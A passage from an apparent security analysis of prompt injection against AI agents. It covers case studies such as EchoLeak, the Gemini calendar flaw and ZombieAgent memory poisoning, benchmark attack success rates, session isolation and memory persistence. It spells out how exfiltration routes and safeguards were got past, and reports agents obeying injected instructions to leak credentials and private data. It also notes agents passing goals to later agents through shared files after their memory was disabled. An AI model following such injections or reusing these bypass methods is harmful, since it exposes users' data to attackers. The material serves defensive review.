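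It is also unclear exactly what property C covers. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, raises the question of whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state. If it doesn't, an agent could comply with the rule in each session while saving an injection to memory for a later session to read.

Human approval is the rule's main remedy for agents that need all three properties, but Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through, the testers' software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of a feature that makes these decisions automatically, so it had an interest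 in showing that people make them badly. Even so, a reviewer who counts on approval to remove property C should first find out how many requests each person will have to judge per day.

Meta says the rule supplements established principles such as least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, spam, or less serious results of injection, such as a false statement in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, including background jobs where stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. The rule is most useful for rejecting a design early. An agent that passes still needs the slower path-by-path check, because developers often use a filter to remove a property, and the filter may have gaps.

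### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from their company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak and reported to Microsoft in January 2025.

The entry point was an email. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a remote outsider who needed no login and sent only one crafted message. The attack is known as "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to click on anything, but the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this likely by including passages on common office topics, such as leave and training new employees. The attacker could reach anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

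The exit was a web address with the stolen data written into it. In the basic version of this attack, which Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, had already seen in a dozen products, the model puts the address in a link and the data leaves when the user clicks. Microsoft had several barriers against this, and Willison explains how Aim Labs got past them:

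- A classifier scanned incoming text for injections but didn't flag the email.
- A filter removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed a less common notation for both.
- A browser policy loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would forward a request to any address.

Since a browser loads images without being asked, the data could leave as soon as Copilot's answer appeared on the screen.

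The automatic version needed all of these gaps at once, so closing any one would have stopped it. Microsoft finalised a patch in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said no attacker had accessed sensitive user data. After the patch, Copilot could still read emails from strangers and reach the rest of a user's mail, because people use it to search all their mail.

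### The Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, that used Google Calendar both to deliver the attacker's text and to take data out. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with a prompt injection in its description. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack bypassed Google Calendar's privacy controls and gave access to private meeting data.

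The invitation had no effect until the user asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Gemini then read all the relevant calendar entries, including the attacker's, and followed the injected instructions. It created a new event containing summaries of the user's private meetings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in some companies' configurations the attacker could see this event. Google confirmed the findings and has since mitigated the flaw.

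No email left the company and Gemini contacted no outside server, so a reviewer who listed only tools that send messages would have found no way for data to leave. Creating a calendar event looks like a change to the user's own data, but a sharing setting elsewhere in the system determines whether others can read it. The reviewer therefore has to find out who can read what each tool writes, including shared documents, tickets, database fields and public code.

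### Later cases from 2026

In May 2026, Willison described a way to steal files through Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. This fits Meta's AB configuration, in which an agent sends only to trusted recipients, but the emails could still leak data because they could contain images stored on outside servers. The user's mail program requested these images when the user opened the message, and an injection could make the agent put private data in an image's address. The most valuable data was a type of link from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, that let anyone who had it download the file.

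In July 2026, Ayush Paul disclosed a flaw in Claude that got around a more careful restriction. Claude could draw on memories of the user's earlier conversations and fetch web pages. Anthropic had anticipated that an injection might lead Claude to write private data into a web address, so code outside the model blocked any address that Claude had composed itself. It allowed only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page Claude had already fetched.

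Paul exploited the last of these permissions. He built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter of the alphabet, and used an injection to make Claude spell out the user's name by following links. Claude chose only from links Paul had supplied, and the site's log recorded each choice, one request per letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, fixed it by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages.

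Meta's example travel assistant has a similar restriction, but allows only addresses from trusted sources. Paul's attack shows why the source matters. An agent can disclose data through any choice the attacker can observe, even if the attacker wrote all the options.

### Exits that do not look like sending

Many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated send data out through an ordinary product feature that a reviewer might list as a way to read or display information. Willison has collected reports of these attacks, including the following five.

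| Product and date | Entry point | Data reached | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | Issue on a public project | Names of private projects | Proposed change to a public project |
| Atlassian connector, June 2025 | Support ticket from an outsider | Internal company data | Reply on the same ticket |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Hidden text in a PDF | Clients' names and revenue | Web search |
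| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Contact form on a website | Email addresses of sales leads | Image in the agent's answer |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page posing as a technical guide | Cloud credentials and code | Page visit by a browser agent |

A search query can carry data out. In the Notion case, the search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so the agent could "search" for an address that contained the client list and pointed to the attacker's server. A query sent to an actual search engine is disclosed to the company that runs it, but usually not to an attacker.

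A link in a message can also leak data before anyone clicks it. Many chat programs fetch each link to show a preview, and that request sends the linked server whatever data the agent has written into the URL.

A list of approved destinations limits these exits only if no attacker can receive data at any destination on it. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers registered it. Antigravity's default list included a public service for logging web requests, where anyone can open an account. In January 2026 the company Prompt Armor found a gap in Claude Cowork, which could connect to only a few domains. One of these was Anthropic's own service for developers, so injected text could include an attacker's account key and tell the agent to upload the user's files to that account. The reviewer should ask who can collect data from each destination, as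 well as who owns it.

### Measuring theft through a web search tool

These cases prove that particular paths existed, but researchers who report a flaw usually report only the attack that worked. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on many models. Their agent had a web tool and access to an invented company's knowledge base, which contained a secret about a project. The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post containing an injection in white text on a white background, which the agent would read but a person would not see. The attack succeeded if the agent looked up the secret and put it in the URL of a request to the researchers' server. The web tool therefore both brought in the injection and could send out the secret.

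Rall and colleagues used 89 attack templates in 12 versions each, including the unaltered original, which gave 1,068 attacks per model. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of them. The next most vulnerable models, Mercury and a large Qwen3 model, leaked it in 29.1% and 28.3%. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. Parameter count didn't predict the result, and models from the same company tended to behave alike. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to safeguards and training, such as OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy.

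Disguising the injection, for example by encoding it or translating it into Hindi, generally made the attack less successful. The test setup had no filters, and the researchers still expect disguises to be useful against agents that have them.

The design made the attacker's task easier in some ways. The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the page into the search results, and the model's own training was the only defense. Other parts of the design favored the models. Each attack ran only once, and some of the most effective templates had been public since 2023, so the companies had had time to train against them. The zeros therefore show that a model resisted a set of known attacks, but not how it would do against someone who revises an attack after each failure.

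### Measuring leaks the user cannot see

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied an entry point that a user may never notice, unlike the hostile page that Rall and colleagues' user chose to open. Many assistants automatically fetch any web address in a conversation and add the page's title, description and text to the context window. The description is normally invisible to someone viewing the page, and in some products mentioning an article is enough to trigger the fetch.

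The researchers, who work at eBay, built an assistant that did this and gave it a tool for making web requests. They put a secret directly in its context window and had the user ask for a summary of a page. They varied three features of the attack:

- the injection was in the page's title, description, body or link text
- the address led to the page directly or through redirects
- the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces

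The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), with 30 runs of each combination. It sent none in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal and the data left only in the web request. Someone testing an agent for data theft therefore has to record what it sends, not just read its replies.

Splitting the secret across requests made the attack less reliable. With direct delivery, success fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where the injection was. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3% of runs, compared with 96.7% when the secret was sent whole, so a filter that inspects each request separately would be more likely to miss the pieces. The finding is plausible, but the measurements are inconsistent. The reported figure for the first three requests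 together is 15.8%. It should be at least 26.3%, because the paper's definition counts a leak in the first request as a leak in the first three.

They also tested several defences, with 30 runs each, against an attack that always worked without them. A rule in the system prompt against following instructions from web content reduced success to 66.7%. Marking the page's text as untrusted data made no difference on its own, but combining it with the rule reduced success to 56.7%. Blocking all domains outside an approved list stopped every leak, although the agent still attempted one in every run. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so the test does not show whether data could leak through gaps like those in the Salesforce and Antigravity lists.

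The 88.1% figure is a poor estimate for a deployed agent because the only model tested was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old by current standards, with a minimal system prompt and a secret already in view. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up favours the attacker, but they suggest that better instruction-following and tool use could make stronger models more vulnerable. Rall and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule, since models of similar size differed widely and some capable ones never leaked the secret.

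## Estimating how often an injection succeeds

An attacker can use a path from an entry point to an exit only if the model follows the injection, and some models do so far more often than others. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Developers now publish it for many new models, so the company with the support desk could compare them before choosing one. But the rate depends on the test, and the same model can score 0% in one and 78.6% in another.

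### What the rate depends on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against it failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Because the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards all changed the result, a figure that omits any of them is of little use to a reviewer.

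Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a leak when any one of the requested items got out, which gives a higher rate than requiring all of them. The decision can matter even more when a control outside the model blocks the attack. In Lan and colleagues' test of a list of approved domains, the success rate would be 100% against the model, counting attempted leaks, but 0% against the whole system, counting stolen secrets.

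The measured success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. An adaptive test, in which the attacker revises the text after each failure, is a better guide than a fixed set of injections to what a determined attacker could do, but it takes more work and is harder to repeat on the next model.

### The newest published figures

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The benchmark came from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Attack success rates for Claude models were by then so close to zero that the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic developed the new benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It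 has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface.

Anthropic published results on this benchmark with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the comparison:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
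| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios involving browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this comparison, which put its own model first on a benchmark it had helped to develop. A later ranking, from a public tracker Gray Swan launched in late 2026, offers a partial check. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models did best, with Gemini 4 Argon compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's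 models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. Moving an agent to an open model to keep data on a company's own servers may therefore make it much more vulnerable to injection.

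OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, so 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. Gemini 4's similar rate of 2.3% comes from a different test, so the two rates don't show which model is safer.

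### How the risk grows with repeated tries

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and one result has no effect on the next, the chance that *k* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of injections succeed and an attacker opens 100 support tickets, the formula 1 − 0.999^100 gives about a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeds. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%. Rounding alone could explain the difference, since "roughly 0.1%" might mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 5% to 14%.

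Rounding can't explain the gap for an older model, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The formula predicts 99.2% for a hundred. In every published pair of figures below, it overestimates the cumulative rate:

| Model and setting | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
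|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to measure how much the models improved. The overestimate most likely arises because scenarios vary in difficulty. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average for a single try is 0.1%. After 100 tries, the attacker has a 63.4% chance of success in the vulnerable scenario and none in the rest, so the average is 6.3%, below the 9.5% calculated from the 0.1% average. Any such variation lowers the cumulative average. Adaptation raises it, because an attacker who learns from failures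 has better odds on later tries. The published figures show only the combined effect.

Neither number can be used to forecast the support desk's risk, because the benchmark averages over scenarios and the company has only one agent. In the example above, the company's risk after 100 tickets would be 63.4% if its agent resembled the vulnerable scenario and zero if it resembled the other nine, so the 6.3% average would be wrong in either case. The benchmark also doesn't cover the support desk's own system prompt, tools or ticket format. And attackers can choose how many tickets to open, unless the company limits the number.

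### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods that search for better text after each failure, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. People competing for prizes also found ways past the defences. The original evaluations had mostly used attacks that predated the defence, but a real attacker can adapt to it.

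Rahman and Kim (2026) found in *The Framing Gap* that an injection could succeed with much less effort. They gave an agent an invented secret and a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted server, then asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tool for sending data only recorded what it would have sent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the page with the injection but not after reading a clean version.

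They started with ten classes of injection:

- direct instructions
- text hidden in the page's code
- poisoned search results
- fake policy footers
- instructions in several steps
- claims that a newer policy applied
- forged tool output
- encoded text
- social engineering
- attempts to steer the agent's choice of tool

GPT-4o resisted all ten attack classes in 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the last class so that sending the secret looked like a routine technical step, or so that the attacker's server looked like the trusted one. The data and the route by which it left stayed the same, but GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials. Gemma 2 9B went from 22% to 86.2%, and GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each rose to 62.5%. Mistral 7B, which had already leaked the secret in 26% of trials, barely changed.

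All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and four of them are small, so the rates are history. The variation between wordings is more likely to carry over. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the strongest attacks and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would succeed about 96% of the time. (The formula gives 89%. The real figure is higher because the attacker never wastes a try on a wording that has already failed.)

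An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every injection works once in a thousand tries, or that one injection in a thousand works every time. Suppose an attacker puts an injection on a web page that 10,000 sessions read. In the first case, the attacker hijacks about ten sessions. In the second, the attacker usually hijacks none, but one who has found the injection that works hijacks all 10,000. Such an injection may be hard to find. Rahman and Kim built thirteen attacks from scratch around new pretexts, and these failed in all 130 trials, but some of the same pretexts worked up to 60% of the time when added to a page that had already succeeded. Once a working page becomes public, other attackers can adapt it with little effort.

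They also tested defences against the rewritten attacks. In the table, the starting rate for GPT-4o was measured with a plain rule against disclosing the secret, and the starting rate for Llama was measured with no defence.

| Defence | Model | Starting rate | Rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule listing specific forbidden actions | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Same rule, extended to cover disclosure "in any form" | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
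| Separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a published training method | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Planner that never sees the page, reader that never sees the secret | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| List of approved destinations | Any | – | 0% by design |

The apparent increases are weak evidence that a defence made things worse, because two identical runs on GPT-4o gave 51 and 64 leaks out of 160, and each condition on Llama was run only once. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at a standard attack of the kind it was trained to resist, while the unprotected model complied with all 20. That protection did not generalise to the rewritten attacks.

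A filter on outgoing messages had the same weakness. It blocked the secret in plain form and in all the encodings it checked for, but when Rahman and Kim used an encoding it didn't cover, the secret got out in every trial. A separate model that screened incoming pages did better, flagging all 80 pages with rewritten attacks and none of the clean ones. But its prompt described the behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat that result as an upper bound.

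The two structural defences, the planner–reader split and the approved list, don't depend on detecting the attack, so the zero successes recorded against them follow largely from their design. Both have drawbacks. The list also blocks legitimate traffic to other servers, and the split suits tasks whose plan doesn't depend on the page's content. The agent took only one step per trial, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent is refused and tries another way.

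An attack's success rate against a model may not hold for a product built on that model. Rahman and Kim tried several of the attacks on ChatGPT, and none succeeded in 48 valid trials, although some had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They couldn't tell whether this was because ChatGPT used a different model, a filter or a better system prompt. With 48 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

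### When the user delivers the injection

Most published success rates for agents measure injections placed in content the agent reads. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which the injection arrived through the user. A researcher posing as a collaborator emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

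Training on the instruction hierarchy couldn't help here, because the instructions came from the user. The steps also looked like normal work, since developers often ask coding agents to read settings and contact outside services. Anthropic says that its model-level defences rely on what the user intends, and that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

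The model could refuse every request to read credentials and contact an outside server, but then it would also refuse legitimate ones. Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model would have stopped the attack, such as keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request. The 96% is the success rate for one prompt, and another might succeed less often. But a low score on indirect injection doesn't show that the agent is protected when a user has been tricked, so a reviewer should ask how often employees paste in prompts that other people wrote.

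### Whether a low rate is low enough

Injection success rates have fallen quickly enough to change some experts' opinions. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Schneier's view that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". A year later, Schneier published the Opus 5 results under a headline that called the model better at resisting prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic went further in a post quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, writing that the success rate drops to "~0" when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes that detect injections and with Auto Mode, which checks Claude Code's actions automatically.

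Anthropic argues that agents can now do work that once took a team, so refusing to use them means giving up more and more, while better models and safeguards make failures rarer. This argument is reasonable for many agents. For example, a company might accept a 2% injection success rate for an assistant that can access only one supplier's invoices, because few people can attack it and a successful attack would gain them little.

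The argument is weaker when anyone can send the agent text, because the attacker then chooses the method as well as the number of tries. For example, Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios against Auto Mode ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are getting more sophisticated, according to iAfrica.

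OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective, which is why it can't stand alone". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

A more resistant model helps the support desk because it stops many attacks and forces the remaining attackers to make more attempts, which someone may notice. But anyone can open a ticket, so the company should choose its isolation assuming that a session will eventually be hijacked. It should use the published rates to choose between models.

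## Separating sessions, users and stored memory

The hypothetical support desk starts a new session for every ticket, so an attacker who hijacks one should not be able to read the conversations in the others. This protection can fail if sessions with separate context windows still use the same files or read the same stored notes.

### What a separate session consists of

A fully separate session starts with a fresh context window. Its code runs in its own process with its own temporary files, usually inside a container or a small virtual machine (a microVM). When the session ends, the provider deletes the container or virtual machine and the files. Containers share the host operating system's core, called the kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own kernel and is generally harder for an attacker to escape.

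Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, uses a container on Anthropic's servers to run code Claude writes. The container uses gVisor, software that sits between a program and the host's kernel, and its files last for one session. Anthropic says the design protects its infrastructure and separates customers from one another. It also means Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer. The container confines only the code, so if the user has connected a mailbox, Claude can still read it through the connector in a hijacked conversation.

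Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, a service for hosting agents, gives each session its own microVM. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service by default shuts the microVM down after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours regardless, and clears its memory. The next request with the same session identifier starts a new microVM, without the old conversation or files unless the developer has saved them elsewhere. AWS doesn't check which user an identifier belongs to, so the developer's software must. If that software sent two customers' requests under one identifier, both would run in the same microVM.

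According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code running inside the microVM can get the credentials of the role that the developer gave the agent, and file permissions have no effect because the agent is the machine's only user. AWS leaves it to customers to prevent prompt injection. The microVM isolates a hijacked session from other sessions and from Amazon's own systems, but the session can still use all the credentials and data it has.

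OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people message through chat apps, separates users much less by default. OpenClaw's *Session management* explains that all direct messages share one session unless the owner changes a setting, and warns that if several people use the agent this way, one could see another's private messages. Each group chat has its own session, and scheduled jobs start a fresh one on every run.

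OpenClaw uses different settings to separate messages and containers. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* says that the sandbox is off by default and that turning it on creates one container per agent unless the owner chooses one per session. If the owner separates Alice's messages from Bob's but keeps one container per agent, Bob's session starts without Alice's messages, but its tools can open any files her session left in the shared container. In a newer version, the owner can require a sandbox for guests, which gives each guest a separate environment. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* says that the same guest's later sessions reuse that environment, so a file planted in one session will be there in the next.

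Even if the support desk gave every ticket its own microVM, a hijacked session could still read the same 40,200 private items, because the customer database and the shared notes are outside the microVM. Session isolation protects only what is inside other sessions, such as their conversations, temporary files and any keys they hold.

### One session per task, user, channel or organisation

The more work a session covers, the more private data ends up in the same context window as an injection. Suppose a company has 200 employees in 20 team channels of ten people each. Each employee gives the company's agent five tasks a day, and each task loads four private documents into the context window. Sessions end overnight, and an injection arrives in the first task of the day.

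| One session for each | Private documents in the hijacked context window by evening | People whose requests the injection can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 4 | 1 |
| User | 20 (5 × 4) | 1 |
| Channel | 200 (10 × 20) | 10 |
| Organisation | 4,000 (200 × 20) | 200 |

These are upper limits, because a real context window might not hold 4,000 documents and summaries would leave some out. They also count only what the agent loads for ordinary work. If all sessions use one company-wide credential, a hijacked session can fetch the same records whichever scope the company chooses.

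One session per task exposes the least data, but the agent forgets everything between tasks, so users have to repeat themselves. Each new container or microVM also takes time to start. One session per user lets the agent remember earlier tasks, but any injection also carries over into later ones. A channel-wide session is reasonable if everyone in the channel may see the same data, which stops being true when a contractor or customer joins. Every member can also write to the shared context window, so one member could plant instructions that take effect when another makes a request. An organisation-wide session is suitable only for information that every employee may read.

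Ending sessions regularly limits how long an injection stays in the context window. By default, OpenClaw starts a new session each day at 4 a.m., and the owner can also set it to start one after a period of inactivity. But starting a new session doesn't remove anything the agent has saved to memory or to a file.

### How an injection outlives its session

According to Anthropic, an injection can survive in product memory, shared workspaces, the files where scheduled agents keep their progress, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for its coding agent. The agent reloads the injection from any of these each time it starts. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared injections carried in the session's own context, in memory, and in reusable skills (stored procedures an agent can load for a task), and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. Some agents that resisted injections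 within a single request still failed when the attack was spread over several requests.

A shared workspace can also carry an injection from one agent to another. InfoQ (2026) describes a newer AgentCore option that lets several specialised agents work in one directory of code, tests and documentation. If one agent copies text from a web page into a file there, another agent with different credentials may read it later. Sessions in separate microVMs can also share data if the developer connects them to common storage, according to the developer blog Classmethod. Some products, such as Claude Code, let sessions message one another directly. Anthropic says that the receiving session can open a file mentioned in a message if its own permissions allow it.

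Switching off the memory feature isn't enough to keep sessions separate. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which some agents used shared files to pass goals to later agents after their memory interface was disabled.

### ZombieAgent

On 8 January 2026, the security company Radware disclosed an attack on ChatGPT's memory, according to SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026). Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that text in a file the user shared with ChatGPT made it save two rules to its memory. The first was to read an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and the second was to remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions before it answered, even in a new chat. The attacker could reach the user's conversations, stored memories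 and connected accounts, such as Gmail. The data left through web requests from OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two restrictions. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and it could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. The first restriction still let ChatGPT read its memory and then use a connector. It also didn't cover the shared file, so ChatGPT could write to memory after reading the file. The second failed because the memory only had to point ChatGPT to the attacker's email, which contained the addresses.

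Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware sells security products for agents, but Bugcrowd, which received the report on OpenAI's behalf, also reproduced the attack. Radware also showed that an attacker could do harm without stealing data, by altering a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

### How often a poisoned memory takes effect

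Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store false information or instructions that influence its later sessions. The attack fails if the agent doesn't store the text, a later session doesn't retrieve it, or the agent ignores it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured each step separately.

The study used 700 pairs of a realistic document and an attacker's goal. Of these goals, 200 concerned an agent's actions, such as how it handles files or runs code. Six models were tested in two arrangements. In one, the model saved memories itself with a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided what to keep. The table gives the results for the 200 action goals. The last column shows how often the agent acted on a poisoned memory that was already in its context window, during a task related to that memory.

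| Model | Stored by the model | Stored by a separate manager | Acted on when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Later sessions retrieved the poisoned memory 94–98% of the time for related tasks and 13–18% for unrelated ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the rates for the three steps gives 6.5% × 94% × 60%, or about 3.7%. The whole sequence, measured directly on related tasks, succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time, depending on the model.

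Sonnet was much safer because it rarely stored the poisoned memory, though it usually acted on the ones it did store. The best point to intervene is therefore when a memory is being stored. Models don't reliably reject poisoned memories themselves, since Sonnet stored 64.2% of them when the attacker wanted to change its conversation, for example by inventing a user preference. The surrounding software also mattered, as GPT-5.5 stored fewer poisoned memories when the researchers ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

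Instructions in the system prompt helped less once the attacker adapted. For the conversation goals, Kimi K2.6 stored 95.0% of the memories with no defence and 6.2% with a carefully optimised prompt, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the researchers revised the attack against that prompt.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed one injection through a longer series of tasks. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences and ran each task in a fresh context window, so the injection could reach later sessions only through memory. They compared five memory systems and planted the injection in a single tool result, normally in the first session. The table covers the 93 sequences whose tasks all came from one setting, such as banking, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Another model revised the "optimised" injections to suit the memory system.

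| Memory system | Standard: first session | Standard: any later session | Optimised: first session | Optimised: any later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 66.7% |

The later-session figures are higher partly because each sequence had between 3 and 35 sessions, which gave the attack more chances. But ordinary testing that covers only the first session would miss these later effects. With Graphiti, the optimised attack succeeded in the first session 4.3% of the time and took effect in a later session in 30.1% of runs.

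Four of the five systems stored some form of the standard injection in nearly every run, so the differences between systems arose mostly after storage. A-MEM returned the injection in about 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in 33%. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the injection word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left it out. This was a side effect of how Graphiti searches, and an attacker could try to word an injection so that the search returns it.

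An agent with a long history is harder to poison but still vulnerable. Yang and colleagues gave the memory systems about 48 harmless conversations before a mixed series of tasks. With this history, the attack never took effect in a later session with Letta, but it did in 45.2% of runs with Memora.

Injections also spread within memory in all five systems tested. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may save a record of what it did, and the record repeats the instruction. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave working copies behind.

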